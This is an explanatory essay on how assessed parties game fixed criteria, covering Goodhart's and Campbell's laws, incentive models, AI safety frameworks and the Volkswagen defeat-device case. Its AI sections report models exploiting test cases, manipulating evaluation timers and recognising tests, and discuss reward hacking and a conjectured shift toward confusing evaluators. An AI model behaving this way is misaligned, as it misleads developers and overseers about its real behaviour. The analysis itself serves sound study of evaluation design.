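# How assessed parties game fixed risk criteria, and whether judgment resists it better

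## What does it mean to game a risk criterion?

Around 1970, private contractors in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, gave extra lessons to schoolchildren who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions from the final test.

Many organisations are assessed against criteria that a regulator, a funder or the organisation itself sets in advance. The criteria specify how to measure a risk or performance and what result is acceptable, and something of value depends on the result. Car makers are assessed this way on exhaust emissions, hospitals on waiting times, banks on possible losses and, since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) on the dangerous capabilities of their models.

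A *fixed criterion* is a test and pass mark set in advance, with a consequence attached to the result. The *threshold* is the value, or the described capability, at which that consequence takes effect. The *assessed party* is the firm, school, bank or AI developer whose risk or performance is in question. The *assessor* is whoever decides whether the criterion has been met, sometimes the assessed party itself. Nearly every criterion rests on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the risk or quality people care about, as a test score is for learning. *Gaming* is improving the measured result without a matching improvement in what it stands for.

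Campbell (1976) reports in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the Texarkana contractors answered the charge of gaming by arguing that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, which they had delivered. Their argument would have been sound if the score really had been the goal. A charge of gaming makes sense only when the criterion stands for something beyond itself and people broadly agree on what that is.

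Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that "gaming" has no settled definition. They cite a popular summary, "hitting the target and missing the point", and exclude conduct that is plainly illegal or for personal gain from their own study of British government accounts. The broader definition above also covers unlawful conduct, because a forged result and a cleverly arranged one both leave the assessor with a number that has improved when the risk has not.

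### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so they chose measures of the money supply, which they could steer and which moved with inflation. The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that each country picked the measure that had until then had the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Needham (2011) writes in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* that the Bank's equations for predicting how much money people in Britain would want to hold were "spectacularly wrong in 1972", a year after the authorities had changed their whole approach to managing credit.

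Goodhart described the British experience at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. His paper, later republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), contains the first reference to what became *Goodhart's law*, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and has said that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The period was also a poor test of the claim, since an oil shock and a property boom and bust could have upset the equations by themselves. But Goodhart was impressed that the relations broke down most severely for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

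Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a regularity may be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions of the period in which the data were collected. Financial institutions can change quickly. McIntyre (2000) gives the usual reason for the monetary case, which is that banks and their competitors can easily devise new types of asset, so a limit on one kind of money pushes business into another. Goodhart also mentions that an authority that has announced a target wants to report success, and may be tempted to look away when it sees someone manipulating the figures.

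Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the subject from the evaluation of social programmes. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in 1974, apparently without any connection to Goodhart's work, and described two "pessimistic laws". The first is that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The second is that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt" the social processes it is supposed to monitor. Later writers usually combine the two as *Campbell's law*.

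Campbell's discussion of police work shows why he wanted both. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. They could leave a complaint unrecorded until somebody had solved the crime, which distorts the statistic but need not change how the police treat a suspect. They could also use plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of earlier unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell cites believed that many of those confessions were false. This damaged the justice system as well as the statistic. Goodhart's law concerns a relation between two quantities that stops holding. Campbell's also covers the effects on the police officers, teachers or soldiers whose work the number was meant to describe, and on the people affected by that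 work.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Perhaps his neatest example compares Chicago's vote count with its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to tamper with it. Investigators apply the same reasoning when they use an *audit measure*, a second measure with no consequences attached, to check whether gains on the first are real. If pupils' scores rise on the test that determines a contractor's pay but stay flat on a comparable test with no consequences, the gain probably doesn't reflect learning.

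The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities, which followed a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin on the history of accountability. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart the more everyone expects them to get one. Strathern's version is shorter than Goodhart's and much stronger. Goodhart wrote of a tendency under pressure, whereas her sentence, read literally, means that making any measure a target ruins it, which neither Goodhart's evidence nor Campbell's could establish. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, complain that people apply the name to several distinct failures without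 separating them.

### Five forms of gaming

Goodhart's original statement did not include the word "gaming", and neither law describes what an assessed party does to game a criterion. A firm can do so in at least five ways, and it can combine them.

*Designing for the test* means building a product around the conditions of the test. Suppose a standard requires a lock to withstand a drill for five minutes and includes a diagram showing where the tester will drill. A manufacturer hardens that spot and uses soft metal everywhere else. The lock passes every time, but a burglar can defeat it by drilling two centimetres to the left.

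*Recognising the test* means detecting when a test is under way, so that a product can pass without performing well in ordinary use. A factory, for example, might wire its ventilation so that the fans run at full power only after an inspector's badge has opened the front gate. In a vehicle, a design element that weakens the emission controls in normal driving but leaves them working during the test is a *defeat device*, and Volkswagen's is the famous case. An AI model may recognise a test without anyone having designed it to. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*, and where it affects behaviour, the results can mislead the developer as well as everyone else.

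Sometimes the assessed party has a say in *what gets measured*. Imagine that a ferry company must report its near-collisions for one week of the year and may pick the week. It picks a calm week in June and reports every figure accurately.

*Stopping just short of the threshold* is harder to condemn. Suppose a depot must install sprinklers once it stores 50 tonnes of solvent, so the manager keeps 49 tonnes on site and orders more often. The fire risk is practically the same at 49 tonnes as at 50. One such depot proves little, since some depots will hold 49 tonnes for ordinary reasons. But if hundreds hold 49 and almost none hold 51, the data show *bunching*, an unnatural concentration of results just on the favourable side of a threshold. An investigator can look for bunching without knowing any manager's motives.

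Finally, an assessed party can game a criterion by *reinterpreting or rewriting* it, without changing the product or the measurement. Suppose a dam's operator must lower the water after finding a "major crack". The operator could record a long fissure as surface weathering, or persuade the board to redefine "major" before the next inspection. Hood and Piotrowska study this kind of gaming in British public spending, where officials put an item of spending into whichever category gets it better treatment. They call it "creative categorization" and argue that it is possible because people define the categories in ordinary language, which leaves room to blur the boundaries. In their view, adding finer categories to stop the practice has drawbacks as well as benefits, because officials can blur the new boundaries too.

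### Fraud, loopholes and honest effort

Hood and Piotrowska liken gaming, in their narrower sense, to tax avoidance, which exploits loopholes, and contrast it with tax evasion, which involves lying about one's income. They illustrate gaming with a possibly apocryphal cartoon from a 1950s Soviet magazine, in which a nail factory meets its annual production target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The planners did not want that nail, but the factory broke no rule and reported its output truthfully, whereas reporting nails it had never made would have been fraud.

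Scores can also outpace learning without any trickery. A teacher may drill her class in the kinds of questions on the test because she sincerely believes the test covers what children need to know. If she is wrong, scores will rise faster than learning, just as they would under a cynical teacher. The Texarkana case fell somewhere between sincere teaching and trickery. Most people thought it scandalous to teach the actual test items, but Campbell reports that they were still debating whether a tutor could properly use similar items from other tests.

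The differences matter mainly because each case needs a different remedy. The threat of prosecution may deter a forger, but preventing the gigantic nail takes a better-drafted target. Threatening the sincere teacher would be absurd, because what she needs is a better test. An assessor who sees only the scores cannot tell these cases apart.

### Fixed criteria and discretionary judgment

Another response is to stop fixing the criterion in advance. Under *discretionary judgment*, the assessor decides on all the available evidence, without being bound by a preset test or pass mark. Fixed criteria and discretionary judgment can be seen as two ends of a scale. A speed camera is close to the fixed end, and a parole board is much nearer the other. A driving examiner is in between, since the rules may set how many faults fail a candidate, while the examiner decides what counts as a fault.

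Although Campbell was pessimistic about numbers, he did not think judgment was the cure. He observed that an administrator who allocates places on a programme by lottery feels that he is "playing God", but does not feel this when he relies on his own "incompetent and partisan" judgment. He also observed that administrators like to be free to make exceptions, even to rules they wrote themselves. He wanted evaluators to use both statistics and the impressions of staff, clients and neighbours. Where the two conflicted, he thought evaluators should treat the statistics as suspect until they understood why, while remembering that the impressions could also be wrong.

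### AI safety frameworks

AI developers have written criteria of this kind for themselves. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It is usually built from *if-then commitments*, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise to strengthen protection against theft of a model, or halt its release, if the model can give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) lists twelve companies with a published policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. METR is a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer, but its survey consists largely of extracts from the policies themselves. The developer usually runs the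 tests, so it assesses itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The incentive is also the reverse of the one in Texarkana, where the contractors earned more when pupils scored well. An AI developer avoids cost and delay when its model scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and it can easily get a low score by putting little effort into the test. The result therefore depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve policies.

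The frameworks differ in how much they fix beforehand. xAI's relies on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft's uses qualitative thresholds to allow flexibility. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still set their own thresholds. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for later revision. This is reasonable because knowledge of the risks is changing quickly, but it also lets a company move a threshold that one of its models is about to cross.

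## Why does a criterion lose its meaning once something depends on it?

Economists usually start from the fact that most jobs consist of several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. Americans were then arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

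### The multitask model

A homeowner hires a builder, who puts effort *m* into something she can measure, such as finishing on time, and effort *u* into something she cannot, such as care over details. She pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured performance, so *α* = 0 means a fixed wage. How burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on his total effort, *m* + *u*, and he is happy to do a certain amount without a bonus.

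With a fixed wage, the builder works up to the point where he would rather stop. He doesn't mind how he divides that time between speed and care, so he divides it as the homeowner asks. If she offers a small bonus for finishing on time, an extra hour spent on speed earns him more money than an extra hour spent on care, which is just as tiring. He therefore moves all his effort from care to speed, though he may work harder in total.

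Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder takes no care. Under that assumption, any bonus does worse than a fixed wage. Economists had already argued for weak incentives on the grounds that performance pay makes workers bear risks they dislike. The multitask result is a separate argument, since it holds even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

The result is extreme because the two tasks compete perfectly for the builder's effort. More generally, the best bonus has the same sign as

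*B*ₘ − *B*ᵤ × (*C*ₘᵤ / *C*ᵤᵤ).

Here *B*ₘ and *B*ᵤ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*ₘᵤ is how much more tiring further work on one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and *C*ᵤᵤ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, *C*ₘᵤ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, or even negative. If work on one makes the other easier, *C*ₘᵤ is negative and the bonus should be larger, because it encourages work on both. So whether teachers should get a bonus for test scores depends partly on whether drilling basic skills makes it easier or harder for them to teach the rest.

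Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with patterns in real contracts. Commercial building contracts often include incentives for finishing on time, while home remodelling contracts rarely do, although delays can badly disrupt a household. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality, but concede that homeowners' frequent changes of plan could also explain it. In American fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This fits the model, since a franchisee also owns the business's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it.

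### A worked example

A regulator's criterion differs somewhat from a bonus because the consequence arrives all at once when the result crosses the threshold, but it shifts effort in the same way. Suppose a firm must pass a safety test. It can spend money on real safety, *s*, or on tuning its product to the test, *g*, and each unit of either costs 1. The score is *s* + 2*g* and the pass mark is 8. Only *s* reduces harm to the public.

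The firm could pass honestly with *s* = 8, at a cost of 8. It could also buy 4 points of each kind, with *s* = 4 and *g* = 2, at a cost of 6. The cheapest way to pass is *g* = 4 and *s* = 0, which costs 4 and leaves the public with no protection. The test might still have looked excellent when the regulator chose it, because no firm had a reason to tune before anything depended on the score, so the score equalled *s* exactly.

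A stricter threshold doesn't help. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 16, the firm doubles its tuning to *g* = 8 and still spends nothing on safety. The criterion can even reduce spending on safety. Suppose a firm has a fixed budget of 5 and would otherwise spend it all on safety. It would then score 5 and fail. To reach the original pass mark of 8, it has to move 3 units into tuning, which leaves *s* = 2.

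The criterion loses its meaning here because the score formula multiplies tuning by 2. If a unit of tuning added only half a point, passing by tuning alone would take 16 units, and the firm would choose *s* = 8 even if nobody policed it. The firm switches between safety and tuning at the point where a unit of each adds the same amount to the score. Real firms probably switch less abruptly, since early units of tuning tend to add more points than later ones. If the first 2 units of tuning added two points each and further units only half a point, the firm would choose *g* = 2 and *s* = 4.

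The problem also disappears when the test is the task itself, so that the score is *s*. If a footbridge has to carry a 10-tonne load, an engineer can put 10 tonnes on it. The builder can prepare for that test only by making the bridge strong enough, although passing it doesn't show that the bridge will still be strong enough after ten years of rust. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) argue more generally that some effort to raise a score is real improvement rather than gaming, and they work out when an evaluator can design a rule that makes people choose improvement.

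### Muddled information

In the worked example, every firm is equally good at tuning. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) covers the case where assessed parties differ. Each party has a *natural action*, what it would do if nobody rewarded the result, and a *gaming ability*, how easily it can push the result up. As the stakes rise, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

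Suppose a firm's score equals its quality plus its gaming ability multiplied by the stakes. Firm A has quality 6 and gaming ability 1, while firm B has quality 4 and gaming ability 4. With no stakes, they score 6 and 4, which is the right order. With stakes of 1, they score 7 and 8, so the worse firm ranks higher. If both had a gaming ability of 4, they would score 10 and 8, and an assessor who knew this could subtract 4 from each. The score becomes less informative because the firms differ in their ability to game, not simply because they game. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) reaches a similar result for assessments with several measured features, where each party distorts a feature in proportion to its ability to distort it.

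In a large population of firms where quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, differences in quality account for all the variation in scores when there are no stakes. That share falls to 80% at stakes of 0.5, 50% at stakes of 1 and 20% at stakes of 2.

An assessor can reduce gaming by giving a score less weight, because firms then have less reason to game it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight an assessor should give such a score. In their example, a naive assessor starts with ungamed data and gives the score a weight of 1. Firms respond by gaming it, so she re-estimates and lowers the weight repeatedly until she settles at 0.7. But she would do better at about 0.6, because the lower weight discourages gaming and makes the scores more accurate.

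Sticking to 0.6 is hard because, once she has chosen it, the improved data would justify a weight of about 0.75. She must therefore commit herself to giving the evidence less weight than it warrants. In the population described above, the naive weight of 1 produces errors as large as ignoring the scores. Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the average squared error by only about a tenth, though the gain can be much larger under other assumptions.

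The theory assumes that gaming ability is irrelevant to what the assessor wants to know, and Frankel and Kartik note that the logic reverses if she values that ability itself. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found something like this in Brazil. The government had used a national school-leaving exam to measure the quality of high schools, so pupils had little personal reason to prepare for it. From 2009 the federal universities, the country's most selective, began to use it for admissions, some immediately and others years later. This let Reyes and colleagues compare similar pupils who sat the same exam at low and at high stakes.

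The gap in average scores between private and public school pupils grew by about 10%, and the evidence suggests test preparation was part of the reason. But the scores also became better predictors of who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations rising by roughly 10–30% depending on the outcome. Private pupils had improved across a broad range of skills, especially those that matter at university. Their preparation seems to have been largely real learning, or at least a sign of traits that help students succeed.

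This is good evidence that higher stakes don't always degrade a measure, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from most safety tests. A pupil who works hard for an exam has probably learned something, but a firm may be good at finding a test's weak points without being good at anything else.

### Which failures need an adversary?

A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to game it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants, and two of them require only that someone chooses things by their scores.

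In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise. An inspector who picks the ten best-scoring factories from a hundred will get some that are very safe and some that were lucky on the day. If luck and safety vary equally and both follow a bell curve, on average only half of a factory's lead over the rest is real. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can adjust for the noise.

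*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relation no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a relation between measured wind speed and damage that holds in ordinary weather may fail in a hurricane. This failure is harder to anticipate because the ordinary data may show no sign of it.

The harm that selection does by itself depends on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further eventually becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, the highest scores may come mostly from error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes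 a formal account that does not assume independence and adds a benign form. Both results count against reading Strathern's version literally.

The *causal* variant needs a regulator who intervenes in the system, but nobody has to deceive her. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If she builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the model stops being accurate.

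Only *adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. Sometimes the agent already has those goals and exploits the regulator's choice of measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant associate with Campbell's law. In other cases the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British paid for dead ones. The Texarkana contractors are another example, since they had no reason to teach the test answers until somebody paid them for scores. An adversary usually works through the other variants, for instance by adding noise or by pushing a measure into a range where it fails. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that several interacting agents can cause such failures by accident as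 well as exploit them deliberately.

The distinction matters in AI because the adversary may be the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers optimise a language model against a *reward model*, a learned substitute for human ratings. If informative answers tend to be longer, for example, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treated adversarial effects as unlikely because the models of the time were too weak to produce them, but warned that this could change. Leading models have since exploited visible test cases, used cached answers or manipulated the timer of an evaluation, according to METR reports cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation.

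### AI systems under finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. *Reward hacking* means that a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They assume that the quality of a model's work has many dimensions, that an evaluation measures only some of them, and that the model responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to allocate.

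Wang and Huang represent how strongly the evaluation influences the model by a number *λ* between 0 and 1. If a quality matters to the designer with weight *w* and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*, the model behaves as if the quality had weight *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*. For an unmeasured quality, *r* is 0, so the weight is (1 − *λ*)*w*. Wang and Huang prove that the model then puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, except in limiting cases where they would have received none anyway, and that the designer gets a worse result than the same effort could have produced.

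The proof establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size. Suppose a model has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, only one of which the evaluation measures, and the value of effort on each grows with its square root. The ideal split is 5 and 5. With *λ* = 0.5, the model puts 8 units into the measured quality and 2 into the other. With *λ* = 0.1, the split is about 5.5 and 4.5, which a designer might never notice. At *λ* = 0 there would be no distortion, however little the evaluation covered. Wang and Huang assume that *λ* is above zero, which is plausible for current systems, but "inevitable" is a strong word for a result that depends on this assumption.

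Wang and Huang acknowledge that their main conclusion is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. They add that AI developers can often inspect a reward model directly, and so can calculate in advance which qualities a system will neglect. For example, if human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the calculation predicts that the model will flatter its users. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a simpler version of this calculation, based on how well a set of tests covers each quality. Wang and Huang leave controlled experiments to future work.

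They also prove a result about *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as browsers and code editors. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero.

Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking grows without bound doesn't follow. In the example with *λ* = 0.5, each unmeasured quality gets 40% of its ideal effort when the evaluation measures one quality out of two, but about 77% when it measures one out of ten. With so little measured, the evaluation draws less effort away from everything else, and Wang and Huang assume that the designer's real aims guide the rest.

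Wang and Huang think a single overall verdict on a piece of work would not avoid the problem, because one number compresses all the work's qualities and discards most of the information about them. It does lose that information, but it would still give the right incentives if it rose with every quality in proportion to its importance. In practice, though, an evaluator who overlooks a quality will also leave it out of the overall verdict.

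This assumes that the evaluation stays fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. A weak system gains more by improving its work, but those gains shrink as it becomes more capable, and eventually it may gain more by confusing the evaluator. This could create a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable system leaves its designer worse off.

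They say that they haven't proved this. The argument needs the extra assumption that evaluations capture less as systems become more capable, and one step of the proof hasn't been verified in general. The timer manipulation that METR reported shows that models sometimes interfere with a test, but not that a threshold of this kind exists. *EvalSafetyGap* sensibly warns against combining neglect of unmeasured qualities, exploitation of test cases and tampering with the test environment into a single rate of reward hacking.

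### When a fixed criterion survives

These models suggest three conditions that help a fixed criterion keep its meaning, and a criterion may not need all of them.

*Broad coverage* leaves the assessed party fewer neglected qualities to take effort from. In the worked example, suppose the regulator adds a second test that measures only *s*, with a pass mark of 3. The firm can now pass both tests with the least effort by choosing *s* = 3 and *g* = 2.5. The public gets 3 units of safety instead of none, but no more than the new test requires.

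Limiting the party's options can also help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" proxies, meaning those where no change in behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true goal. If a party can vary its behaviour freely, every unhackable proxy is either useless or equivalent to the goal. If it must choose from a finite list of options, then under mild conditions a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though a regulator may not be able to find it.

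*Costly gaming* means that cheating the test takes more effort or money than satisfying its purpose. Hidden and randomised tests are meant to make cheating harder, and the difficulty of lobbying the assessor matters too. But making a test somewhat harder to game may not reduce gaming. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that where scores determine prices, such as wages or credit terms, partly fixing a very gameable measure can increase gaming, because people trust the measure more and attach more money to it. The paper finds that this never happens where scores allocate a fixed number of places by rank. A pass mark is neither a price nor a ranking, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but a regulator who improves a test should expect others to rely on it more.

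*Low stakes* remove the motive for gaming. If passing is worth less than 4 to the firm in the worked example, it won't tune its product, and its score will reflect its real safety. But it will also have no new reason to become safer, so the regulator gets an accurate measurement and gives up influence. A pass mark makes this trade-off harder because it concentrates the stakes at one point. A firm with *s* = 7 can pass by spending half a unit on tuning, however small its shortfall in safety. Regulators also tend to set thresholds where the possible harm is serious and compliance is expensive, and low stakes are hardest to arrange there.

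## How did car makers pass emissions tests with cars that polluted on the road?

A car model that fails its emissions test cannot go on sale, yet the test covers only a tiny sample of the driving the car will do. From 1990 the European Union (EU) used the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. The car stood in a laboratory with its driven wheels turning on rollers, while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments measured the exhaust. The rules also fixed the temperature and humidity of the room.

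The American test has a different speed pattern but works in much the same way. Regulators set such strict conditions because emissions vary with the weather, the road and the driver. Without a standard routine, nobody could fairly compare two models or repeat a disputed measurement. But publishing the routine also showed car makers exactly which conditions their emission controls had to handle.

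### How a car can recognise a test

A modern car's computer already receives most of the information it needs to tell a laboratory from a road. Bernard, German and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that advises governments on vehicle emissions, list the clues in *Catching Defeat Devices* (2019). In the laboratory the car runs on rollers, so the steering wheel stays straight. Often only the driven wheels turn, so the antilock brake sensors register different speeds at the front and back. Satellite navigation shows the car staying in one spot although the engine is working hard. Some of this detection has an innocent purpose, since a car's safety systems may stop the wheels on the rollers unless someone first puts the car into a special mode.

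Software can also detect a test from the car's speed pattern. A car that follows the published routine will have covered a known distance after 100 seconds and another after 200. The software can track distance and time since the engine started and compare them with the routine. A car in traffic soon departs from it. This resembles evaluation awareness in an AI model, except that engineers have to build it.

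Car makers have a reason to game emissions tests mainly with diesel cars. A diesel engine runs with excess oxygen, which saves fuel but rules out the cheap catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides from petrol exhaust. These gases can cause severe breathing problems. A diesel's maker can reduce them by sending some exhaust back through the engine, by trapping them in the exhaust system, or by injecting a urea solution that helps break them down. Bernard and colleagues estimate that a trap for a two-litre car costs about $360 and a urea system $800, and that letting the engine produce more nitrogen oxides can improve fuel economy by 2–5%. In the terms of the multitask model, clean exhaust competes with price and fuel economy, and buyers notice only price and fuel economy.

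### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides would take full effect the following year. In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017, the company admitted that supervisors had realised they could not build a diesel that met the limits and still attracted enough customers. Engineers wrote software that recognised the speed patterns used in standard US emissions tests. When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls in a mode that met the limits. The rest of the time it substantially weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

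The idea came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 an engineer who had looked at Audi's software warned colleagues by email that its only function was to beat the test and that they could not possibly use it in the American project. Others objected that autumn. In November a supervisor heard what the software did and told the team to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

By 2012, parts were failing in Volkswagen cars on American roads. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode during ordinary driving, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could withstand for long periods. They made the software better at recognizing tests. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, and the software also checked whether the steering wheel had moved. Volkswagen installed the new software in new cars and later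 in older ones during maintenance, while employees told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

Audi's engineers used a different method in a larger engine. Their software injected less urea on the road than in the test, because using more would have required a bigger tank that took up boot space. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States. The stricter limit had given them a motive to cheat, much as the higher pass mark in the earlier worked example only led the firm to tune its product harder.

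### Three diesel cars on the road

The study that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. Researchers had measured high emissions on European roads, so the ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesels built for the American limits. Thiruvengadam recalls in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* that the university received about $69,000 for the work and that luck played a major role.

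*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on five California routes that included cities, motorways and hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 met the standard except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

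The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, also tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, and both passed. The Jetta emitted 22 milligrams per kilometre there, against a standard of about 43. On the road, it emitted roughly 650 to 1,500 milligrams per kilometre, which is 15 to 35 times the standard.

Some difference was to be expected, because real driving involves hills and sharper acceleration. But the team had found no fault codes in the cars, and it had started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the standard on most kinds of road. The Passat's own controls also worked in some conditions. It averaged six times the standard on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but its emissions fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed.

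Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. They found that the cars' official results differed greatly from an audit measure, their emissions on the road, but Thiruvengadam stresses that the team did not find a defeat device. Only someone with the power to question the manufacturer could establish why the results differed.

### From the report to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the university submitted its final report. They formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October employees told the California regulator that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. Over the following months Volkswagen offered several repairs, none of which addressed the real cause.

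The regulator, working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran more of its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Eventually the American authorities threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015 Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have continued to hide the cheating at a meeting the next day, but an employee disregarded instructions and explained there that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, and on 18 September the EPA made the case public. Some employees had meanwhile destroyed documents.

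Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017). Bernard and colleagues put its total American fines and remedies at more than $25 billion. Repeating the standard test would never have exposed the software. Regulators discovered it because they had measurements from outside the test and could refuse to certify new cars until someone explained those measurements.

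Volkswagen also admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide contained the software. European authorities had less excuse for being surprised than the Americans. According to a parliamentary text published by Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, they had the ICCT's results at the same time as the Americans. They also had evidence about other manufacturers. In 2011 the European Commission's own scientists had reported diesel cars emitting up to 14 times the limit on the road. ICCT (2014) then combined measurements from 15 recent diesel cars on 97 trips. Their emissions averaged about seven times the European limit, according to Scientific American's *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*.

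### Official and real fuel consumption

A car maker can also lower its results without software that recognises a test. The clearest case is carbon dioxide (CO₂), which a car emits in proportion to the fuel it burns. In 2009 the EU set a target for the average CO₂ emissions of new cars of 130 grams per kilometre by 2015, and then 95 grams in 2020–21. Manufacturers that miss their individual targets pay a penalty. The EU used results from the old laboratory test to decide whether they had met them.

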